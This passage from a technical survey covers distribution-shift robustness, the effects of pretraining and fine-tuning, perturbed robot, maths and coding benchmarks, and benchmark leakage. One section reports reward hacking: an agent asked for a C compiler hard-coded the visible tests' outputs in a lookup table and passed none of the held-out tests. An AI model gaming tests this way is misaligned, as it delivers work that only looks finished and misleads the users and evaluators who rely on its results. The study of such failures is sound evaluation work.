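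The line is straight only after a change of scale, because accuracy can't go above 100% and a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually reach that limit. The usual remedy is probit scaling. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns an accuracy into a number without limits: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) compared scales in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, using ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a repeat of its test set. R² was 0.984 for plain accuracies, 0.995 with probit scaling and 0.996 with a similar function, the logit, which they preferred.

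Taori and colleagues used this regularity to define effective robustness. In the probit version, the experimenter fits a slope *a* and an intercept *b* to a set of baseline models and then calculates

predicted changed accuracy = Φ(*a* · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *b*)

effective robustness = observed changed accuracy − predicted changed accuracy

Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, and a model scores 90% on the original test. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, and subtracting 0.5 gives about 0.78, which Φ converts to a predicted accuracy of 78.3% on the changed test. If the model actually scores 84% on that test, its effective robustness is 5.7 percentage points.

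The same line predicts a drop of 19.7 points for a model that starts at 60% and 2.4 points for one that starts at 99%. Better models can therefore have smaller raw drops without being unusually robust. The table gives all the measures for the two models in Taori and colleagues' example (A and B) and for the model just described (C), assuming a ten-class test and an oracle that scores 88%.

| Model | Original | Changed | Raw drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop | Shortfall | Effective robustness |
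|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 6.3% | 7.1% | 13 | +11.6 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 15.6% | 17.5% | 12 | −2.3 |
| C | 90% | 84% | 6 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 4 | +5.7 |

Model A looks best on every measure of the drop and on effective robustness, but it has the lowest score of the three on the changed test. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to the pixels. On a test made from neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than the same network without that training. Their effective robustness rose because they got worse at both tests, especially the original one.

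The size of the typical drop also matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that an effective robustness of 4 points is a lot when models usually lose 5 points, but not much when they usually lose 25.

### When the line fails

On some shifts, models' scores on the original and shifted data do not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues found the clearest case in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% on the original slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A line can still be fitted to such data, but the difference between a model's score and the line's prediction is meaningless.

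A linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data may be less common than the early studies suggested. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 pretrained networks and tested them on 172 pairs of original and changed datasets. Only some pairs produced a rising line. In others, the networks had nearly the same accuracy on the original data but very different accuracy on the changed data, or they all failed on the changed data, or the two accuracies seemed unrelated. The researchers never saw higher accuracy on the original data go systematically with lower accuracy on the changed data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels together with irrelevant features that a model can pick up.

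How the experimenter chooses the test items can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply with accuracy, so they had to fit two lines. Any changed test built from items that fool certain models, such as Spurious ImageNet, could have the same problem.

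Effective robustness compares a model with the baseline models, so the score depends on which baselines are used. If they all rely on the same background cues, a new model that relies on those cues just as much will fall on the baseline line and score zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model is free of shortcuts. If a model is more accurate than all the baselines, its prediction comes from extrapolating the line beyond the data.

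### What the initial weights can change

Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.2. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that adding more of the same kind of data does not change effective robustness.

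Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of when pretraining helps, starting from a theorem about logistic regression. This is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input *x* by a weight, adds up the results to get *w*·*x*, and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the loss

L(*w*) = Σ log(1 + e^(−*y* *w*·*x*))

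where the sum runs over the training examples and *y* is +1 or −1 according to the right class. Pretraining comes in through the initial weights. The theorem needs two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace, meaning that there are some directions in which they never vary, and the loss must have a minimum. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Each training example pushes the weights by some multiple of its own input *x*. Every step of training therefore moves the weights within the subspace that the training inputs span.
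2. The part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to the subspace never changes. It has no effect on the training loss either, because its product with any training input is zero.
3. Within the subspace, the loss has exactly one lowest point. With a suitable step size, training reaches it from any starting point.

The final weights are therefore

final weights = *w*\* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the subspace)

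where *w*\* depends only on the training data. For a test input inside the subspace, the second term drops out, and pretraining has had no influence on the prediction. For an input outside it, the initial weights still count.

In the cats and dogs example, suppose each photograph is described by two numbers: +1 for a cat or −1 for a dog, and +1 for indoors or −1 for outdoors. Suppose also that every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, and that about 12% of the labels are wrong, so that the loss has a minimum. Because the two numbers are always equal in the training data, training determines only the sum of their weights, which settles at about 2. The difference between the weights keeps its starting value. If pretraining left the animal weight 2 higher than the setting weight, the final weights are about 2 and 0, and the model recognises outdoor cats. If pretraining left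 them equal, both end at about 1, and the weighted sum for an outdoor cat is 0, so the model rates cat and dog equally likely. Once the training data include some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, they determine both weights, whatever the starting values.

How far this carries over to neural networks is an empirical question. The second condition excludes data that a straight boundary can classify perfectly, because the loss on such data keeps falling as the weights grow, and large networks often fit their training data perfectly. Being in the subspace is also a weaker requirement than being in-support, because the subspace includes inputs far from all the training data, provided they differ only in directions in which the training inputs also vary.

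### Pretrained image classifiers under shift

To test the idea, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four changed versions of ImageNet:

- **Spurious tint (in-support).** In training, half of the images have a faint tint whose colour depends on the class, and the other half have a random tint. In the test, all tints are random.
- **Label shift (in-support).** Half of the classes are rare in training and common in the test, and the other half the reverse.
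- **Unseen tint (out-of-support).** Only the test images are tinted.
- **Flip (out-of-support).** The test images are upside down.

The baseline line came from a vision transformer trained from scratch and tested at many points during its training. Two pretrained transformers of the same size, one of them CLIP, were then fine-tuned on the same data. They had substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support shifts and close to none on the other two.

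The results were similar on natural shifts. The baseline was 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, compared with 55 models that others had pretrained on various datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On sketches, some of the pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, which looks much like the original, the best pretrained model was only 1.8 points above the line, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

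The researchers also compared the in-support and out-of-support images within each changed dataset. Pretraining helped much more with the out-of-support images, both for sketches and for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Those images are harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained after the researchers reweighted them to match the in-support images in difficulty. The in-support groups are small, with 588 images from ImageNet-R and even fewer sketches.

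From this they draw a rule of thumb: pretraining can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input, but it doesn't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data. Their appendices contain several exceptions. When 90% of the training images, rather than half, had the class colour, pretraining did help somewhat with the spurious tint, presumably because images with random tints had become so rare that handling them was closer to extrapolation. A similar effect may explain why pretrained language models sometimes do better when a shortcut stops working, since they can learn more from the few training examples that contradict it. Very light fine-tuning also preserved some robustness on the same shift, but lowered accuracy on both tests. Pretraining can also do harm. A model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, was still sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10,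 which has no such class.

The rule dates from 2024 and is based mainly on image classifiers. LENS is more recent and covers language models, but it can't test the rule because it includes no models trained from scratch.

The benefits of pretraining and of correcting for bias should therefore add up. In a test on satellite images from later years, models were scored by their accuracy in the region of the world where they did worst. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the final layer on data that gave each region equal weight. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them worked best.

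### Sixty-four examples without the shortcut

If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, the fine-tuning dataset may not need to be large or varied, as long as it is free of the shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, by training models to tell blond hair from other colours. In the dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a shortcut.

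The small fine-tuning set consisted of 32 portraits of women and an edited copy of each with the opposite hair colour. The edits changed only the hair region, so nothing but hair colour predicts the label in these 64 images. CLIP fine-tuned on them had high accuracy, and its accuracy on the worst-scoring of four groups (blond and non-blond women and men) was well above the line for models trained from scratch. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was barely above that line. Although the small set contained no men, the pretrained model still did better on men than expected from models trained from scratch on similar data.

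The figure of 64 images slightly understates the data the method used, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. CLIP could also classify the images before any fine-tuning, with "blond" and "non-blond" as class names, and Yang and colleagues' tests found no weakness on blond men at that stage. Fine-tuning on 64 images may therefore have preserved robustness that CLIP already had and that training on the full dataset would have destroyed.

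### How fine-tuning can lower the zero-shot score

Fine-tuning can damage performance under shift even when the training data contain no shortcut. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only the final layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. It used ten shifts, including one from black bears and sloth bears to brown bears and polar bears. On the original tests, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. On the changed tests, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Fine-tuning did better on only two of the changed tests, which were built to resemble the original as closely as possible.

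Training changes nothing in directions the training data don't cover, which is the fact behind Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem. In a two-layer network, this can be harmful. Suppose the right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the pretrained layer already computes this, with a weight of 1 on each input. A new final layer multiplies the result by a number *v*, which starts at 0. In the training data, *x*₂ is always 0.

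Linear probing changes only *v*, which rises to 1, and the model is then right everywhere. Fine-tuning changes *v* and the weight on *x*₁ together until their product is 1. With small steps from this starting point, *v* ends at 0.79 and the weight on *x*₁ at 1.27. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but the weight on *x*₂ is still 1, so the model multiplies *x*₂ by 0.79 when it should multiply it by 1. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion: the final layer fits the changed weight on *x*₁ and no longer fits the unchanged weight on *x*₂.

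"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves for two-layer linear networks that, when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs include directions absent from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning is worse than linear probing under shift at every point in training. Stopping early should therefore not help much, and in the paper's experiments it didn't. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen on the shifted test data, which gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy against 67.1% for linear probing.

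The direct evidence for distortion in real networks is weaker. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of original-type images by an average of 0.0188 and those of the changed images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 11%. The remedy suggested by the theory still worked well. Since the theory attributes the distortion to a final layer that starts out wrong, Kumar and colleagues trained that layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. This moved the features about a twentieth as far and gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of test, 85.7% and 68.9%.

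Pretraining still helped. In Kumar and colleagues' conference slides, a network trained from scratch on the animal photographs scored 58.2% on the changed test. Fine-tuning the pretrained network reached about 78%, and linear probing reached 82.2%. With poorer pretrained features, fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing. The remedy of training the final layer first does not help with shortcuts. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, it gave no extra robustness on the in-support shifts.

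### Robustness during fine-tuning

The stopping point matters especially for effective robustness, which Andreassen and colleagues measured after each epoch of fine-tuning. In pretrained models it rose to a peak and then declined, while networks trained from scratch never had much of it. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained models had lost it on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and on a set of everyday objects photographed in varied scenes. This fits the later finding that pretraining helps most with unfamiliar kinds of image.

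During the decline, accuracy was still rising on both the original and the changed test, but it rose more slowly on the changed test than the line predicts. Stopping at the peak gives a model that looks more robust for its accuracy but is less accurate on both tests, so anyone comparing models should state when training stopped.

It is unclear what causes the decline. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images back into the training, it kept 63%, but its effective robustness was no higher. Feature distortion can't be the whole explanation either. CLIP has considerable effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 without fine-tuning, but none after only its final layer is trained, which leaves the features unchanged.

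### What a low zero-shot score leaves undecided

A zero-shot score well below an oracle's on a sound test shows that the model as trained does the changed task badly. If the shift is in-support, the likely cause is a bias in the fine-tuning data, which a larger pretrained model probably won't fix. If the shift is out-of-support, the model may never have learned what it needs, or it may have learned it in pretraining and lost the ability to use it during fine-tuning.

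The zero-shot score can't separate these last two cases. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the same pretrained CLIP scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R after full fine-tuning and 70.6% after training only the final layer, though the two versions' scores on ImageNet itself were only two points apart. Someone who saw only the 52.4% might have concluded that CLIP's features were poorly suited to paintings and cartoons.

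## What happened when cues were removed from robot, maths and coding benchmarks

Robot policies, maths solvers and coding agents have all scored lower when researchers changed a familiar benchmark, and some lost nearly all their points. Most of these studies report only zero-shot scores, so interpreting a drop requires knowing exactly what changed and whether the task stayed the same.

### Moving the objects on a robot benchmark

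A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks. The instruction, objects, goal and scenery don't change, and the objects' starting positions shift by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore score well by replaying a memorised movement.

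Zhou and colleagues changed these features and ran three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, 50 times on each task. Moving the objects or changing the goal cut success rates from above 90% on the standard test to 0.0% in the worst cases. The models often coped better with recoloured or resized objects, reworded instructions and new scenery. With the objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, while the other two models scored zero. When the researchers moved an object gradually farther from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 stopped at roughly 0.4.

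When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the robot arm still reached for where it usually stood and closed on nothing. When alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When the instruction was "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before. Each example is a single run, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, several of them versions of OpenVLA-OFT, on LIBERO under seven kinds of change. The table gives drops in percentage points from each model's standard score, which ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%.

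| Change | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved or turned | 62.1 | 19.1 | 90.9 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 60.1 | 44.9 | 87.6 |
| Image noise or blur | 39.8 | 9.7 | 70.3 |
| Objects added or moved | 29.7 | 15.2 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 | 72.1 |
| Instruction reworded | 25.3 | 14.0 | 49.7 |
| Background textures | 23.1 | 2.8 | 64.6 |

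The row for objects combines two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm to several of the models, but moving the target object did a lot of harm, which agrees with the results in LIBERO-PRO.

A small drop in success doesn't always mean that a model can handle the change. Three models that lost little under new lighting use a camera on the robot's wrist as well as the main camera. These models succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts when Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, but success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera. New lighting mostly affects the main camera's view, so the models could rely on the wrist camera. Testing changes one at a time can also understate their combined harm. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 trials per condition, two changes together lowered success by more than their separate effects would predict.

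### Robots that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instructions caused an average drop of 25.3 points, the second smallest in the table. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small drop. A model might understand the new wording, pick out only a keyword such as the object's name, or not use the instruction at all, in which case no rewording could lower its score. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some rewordings replaced the object's name with a description, and OpenVLA-OFT still lost very little.

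To decide between the other two, they first gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks and fell substantially only on the long, multi-step tasks. They then named a different object in the same scene, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", and changed the goal to match. Success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they inspected, the arm tended to reach for the original object.

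Swapping the target is a better test than blanking the instruction because there is still a right response. When the instruction is blank, the model can reasonably guess the usual task from the scene. A model that fails after a swap could still have understood the instruction but been unable to grasp the new object, so the important evidence is that the arm went for the old one. A count of how often this happened, like the one in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, would strengthen the case.

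The conclusion also fits some models better than others. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points when the instruction was reworded and π0 lost 33.2, so the wording clearly affected them. But a model could learn to ignore instructions if each training scene always comes with the same one, because the instruction then adds nothing to what the camera shows.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found both patterns on one benchmark of 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. They trained ACT, a small model without robot or web pretraining, and π0.5, which has had both, on 100 demonstrations of each task. They then replaced the instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words, or nothing.

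ACT was barely affected by any of these. With a paraphrase, its success rate changed by an average of −0.28 on the one-armed tasks and −0.57 on the two-armed ones, compared with −19.16 and −24.0 for π0.5. The paper gives all four figures as percentages, but it also gives a relative change of −63.6% for π0.5 on the two-armed tasks with the same paraphrases, which seems to contradict the −24.0.

The two sets of figures probably differ because the first is in percentage points and covers only tasks on which the model originally succeeded at least 10% of the time, as in the accompanying chart. The −24.0 can't be a change in points over all the two-armed tasks, because π0.5 originally succeeded in only 12.6% of attempts on them. The −63.6% covers all the tasks and measures the change relative to the original rate. A drop of 24.0 points is 63.6% of a starting rate of about 38%, which is plausible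 for the tasks π0.5 did best on. Both figures are correct, but the second includes tasks on which π0.5 almost never succeeded, where a few lucky runs can change the percentage a lot.

A robot that follows its instructions should fail when they come from another task, because the score still counts success at the original task. In this condition, π0.5 lost 87.8% of its success on the two-armed tasks, while ACT lost almost nothing. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its instructions, and this comparison supports that explanation better than the paraphrase results do.

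π0.5 does react to language, but not in a way that shows much understanding. Removing the instruction cost it 72.2% of its success, only a little more than rewording it did. It may have become tied to the exact wording of its training instructions.

These results come from simulation. Morgan and colleagues repeated five of the tasks with ACT on a real arm, under seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The change in success relative to the unchanged task differed between simulation and reality by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

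### Which changes keep the task the same

The robot studies list very different changes in the same tables. These changes are easier to interpret when grouped by what the robot should do in each case.

| Change | Right response | Result for a robot that ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded, background replaced | Same goal, same movement | Succeeds |
| Object or arm moved | Same goal, different movement | Fails |
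| Different object named | Different goal | Fails |
| Instruction blank, or target missing | None | Repeats its usual movement |

Zhou and colleagues define a task as an instruction, an environment and a success condition. Moving or recolouring the objects keeps the success condition, while their "task" change replaces it. A low score after a task change is therefore evidence that the model can't do something new, not of a performance gap on the old task. Both kinds of change contribute to the headline 0.0% result.

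A change can alter a task's difficulty even if the goal stays the same. In Colosseum V2, one task is to scoop up a banana, and a larger banana is easier to scoop. Moving an object can also make it harder to reach.

An oracle model gives some idea of how much of a drop is avoidable. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and conditions. On their full benchmark, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of those failures came from a lack of variety in the original training data. With the arm starting in a different pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Either this change makes the task much harder or the extra demonstrations didn't cover it well enough. Because the model was trained on so much new data, we can't infer from its improvement what it could already do.

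### Renumbered maths problems

In arithmetic, an experimenter can alter a problem so that its answer changes, then calculate the new answer exactly. GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths word problems. GSM-Symbolic, an earlier test, used symbolic variants of these problems to question whether high scores on GSM8K reflected stable reasoning. On 100 problems, a model with a long-run accuracy of 90% will typically score between 84% and 96%, so a difference of a few points between two sets of variants may be due to chance.

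Many earlier methods needed people to write the templates. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the work with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. GPT-OSS writes the calculation as a formula,

total = *a* + *a* ÷ *d*

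with *a* = 48 and *d* = 2. A program checks that this gives the original answer, 72. GPT-OSS then proposes new values, here 30 and 5, and lists the phrases to replace, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". The program makes the replacements and calculates the new answer, 36. It discards any problem that fails one of a series of checks, for example because an old number is still in the text.

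The numbers stay small, which matters because language models make more arithmetic errors with large ones. Difficulty can still change a little, since taking a fifth of a number is harder than halving it.

Barker and colleagues renumbered only problems that GPT-OSS had originally solved and gave them to three models. They did the same with MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter, more uniform problems.

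| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, renumbered | MAWPS, renumbered | MultiArith, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

The paper reports drops on GSM8K of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points, in the order of the table. It measures them from a baseline of 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every source problem, but the other two models would have got some of the originals wrong.

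The paper's totals show roughly how much this matters. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 original problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659, so DeepSeek-R1 must have solved between 1,544 and 1,659 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, or 81.9% to 88.0%. If the renumbered problems are typical of those 1,885, DeepSeek-R1's real drop was between 1.3 and 7.4 points. The same calculation for Gemma4 gives 6.0 to 12.1 points. The renumbered problems may have been easier than the rest, which would make the real drops larger, but the published drops for these two models are probably still far too high.

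The figure for GPT-OSS is fairer but still imperfect, because a model that solves a problem once won't always solve it again. A second run on the unchanged problems would probably also have scored below 100%.

Some of the renumbered problems may also be faulty. Only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K problems (39%) passed the checks, compared with about 95% in the two simpler sets. GSM8K stories often mention the same quantity in several places, and an edit that misses one of them makes the problem inconsistent. The checks caught so many faulty edits that they may have missed a few others. If all three models failed on the same problems, that would be a reason to check those problems for errors first.

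### Pairing edits that keep the answer with edits that change it

A model that recalls an answer from the gist of a question will pass a paraphrase test, as will a robot that ignores its instructions. Changing a number in the question reveals the recall, because the model will still give the old answer.

| How the model gets its answer | Question paraphrased | One number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Works it out | Right | Right |
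| Recalls it from the exact wording | Probably wrong | Old answer, or a failure |
| Recalls it from the gist | Right | Old answer |

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both edits on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They tested three sizes of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they kept only the problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning. Recall is most likely on those problems, so the results don't describe the benchmark as a whole.

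In English, the largest model correctly answered 81% of the paraphrased problems without written reasoning and 99% with it. When one number was changed, it still gave the old answer to 32% of the problems without reasoning and 20% with it. Rates were broadly similar for the smaller models and in most other languages.

These figures are upper limits on recall. About 10% of the edits didn't change the answer, so the old answer to those problems was still correct. If the largest model got all of them right, it gave an outdated answer to about 24% of the other English problems without reasoning and to 11% with it. The scoring also allowed ten attempts, so a match presumably means that the old answer came up at least once, which could also happen through a wrong guess.

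Liu and colleagues' stronger evidence against memorisation comes from the number edits. On most of the edited problems the model did not return the old answer, and writing out its reasoning made it less likely to do so. They also cite the good paraphrase scores, but a model that remembered only the gist of the original problems would produce the same scores.

### Modified coding tasks

Software tasks can change in the same way, with a new requirement and new tests to match. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Datacurve, the benchmark's developer, wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, which makes contamination less likely. Hand-written tests check how the finished program behaves.

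In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the solutions and tests. One change requires lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication from the following month, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

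The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Each model attempted each original task four times and each modified task twice. Even if repeated attempts at the same task added no information, the standard error of each drop would be at most about 7 points.

It is more difficult to rule out that the new version of the test is simply harder, since it adds a requirement that the models can get wrong. The replication presents the drops as a sign that the models are overfitted to the original benchmark, but it includes no check that the two versions are equally hard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept 82% of its original score and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept 81%. Without any overfitting, the models would get about these scores if each met the added requirement about four times in five and did everything else as well as before.

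However, a requirement such as lowercase file names is easy to meet, so an agent that misses it is more likely to be following a habit than to lack the skill. But the replication gives only overall scores, which don't show how much of the drop came from trivial changes and how much from demanding ones.

Several controls could show whether the modified tasks are harder or the models are overfitted to the originals. A model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out can't be overfitted to it, so if its score drops as much as the others', the modified tasks are harder. Programmers new to both versions could attempt them, half starting with the original and half with the modified version. The experimenter could also remove a requirement from some tasks, which should make them easier, so an agent that does worse on them is probably following the old version.

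### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looks for fit within a single task. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run any number of times. Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine features, as users will do according to the specification. For a database program, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query.

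The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21.

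The gap between visible and held-out test scores is used as a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the tests without doing what the user wanted. In the clearest case, an agent asked for a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier, the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it selected programs by their visible score.

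Zhao and colleagues found few such exploits. Much more often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. The agent may still have been trying to write a good program.

The gap could therefore arise here too because the held-out tests are harder. The researchers' own solutions pass both sets of tests, which proves that the held-out tests are fair but not that they are equally hard. If a program gets each feature right 90% of the time, independently, it will pass a test that needs three features only 73% of the time. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which is consistent with the held-out tests being harder.

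Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agent could combine features when the visible tests covered this. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that combining the features was itself difficult.

### Hidden rules and leaked answers

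A drop in score can't show whether a model has practised similar tasks or has seen the test itself. Knowledge that the model could only have got from the test is better evidence that it has seen the test.

Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to do on a computer and grades the results with hidden tests. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from those hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task to contradict one of these rules, which is the same test as changing a number in a maths problem, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

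The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used one attempt per task and another language model as the judge. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of them, and Kimi K3 on 1. When the researchers began the models' reasoning with a request to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

Some of these matches may be good guesses. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the newer model listed the ranges of all four voices exactly as they appear in the hidden test. Musicians commonly know these ranges, so one such match proves little. Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same developer, could probably make many of the same guesses, so its 6 tasks out of 66 are a rough estimate of how many matches come from guessing or from errors by the judge. The 9 tasks are the more cautious figure for the newer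 model, because asking a model to list instructions can lead it to make some up.

For the pretrained models that wrote out other test questions, the evidence of exposure is much stronger. How much the exposure raised their scores is another matter. The harsh scoring in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which marks every leaked item wrong, is called the Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack score = unleaked items answered correctly ÷ all items

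For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 80.1% of GSM8K problems were leaked. Leaked problems earned no credit, so the highest possible score was 19.9%, and the model's score fell from 91.21% to 17.21%. These figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems that weren't leaked and about 92% of those that were.

| Benchmark | Leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on unleaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
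| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.21% | 17.21% | about 86% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.60% | 14.20% | about 97% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.66% | about 100% |

The last column is calculated from the other three, and for HumanEval it is based on only six problems. The leak may still have made a difference, because the method counts an item as leaked only if the model reproduces the question and answer in full. The other items may also have been in the training data. ERNIE's ability on GSM8K could be well below 86%, but nothing here suggests that it is as low as 17%. New problems, or existing ones with changed numbers, would give a better estimate than either figure.

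The same problem affects the ranking. ERNIE fell from first of four models to last, which shows that it had the most leakage but is little evidence of whether it is the worst at the tasks.

### Training on narrow data

In all of these studies, researchers try to work out from a finished model what its training was like. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, instead controlled the training. They trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from scratch under four conditions:

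- **Varied data** throughout.
- **The same varied data**, but with a learning rate that stayed high.
- **Repetition.** For the first half of training, a random tenth of the data appeared ten times and the rest not at all.
- **Rewriting.** For the first half, another language model had rewritten the data into common words and standard forms.

The last two conditions returned to varied data for the second half. They stand in for what happens when developers select data to suit a benchmark, but no condition used benchmark-like data directly.

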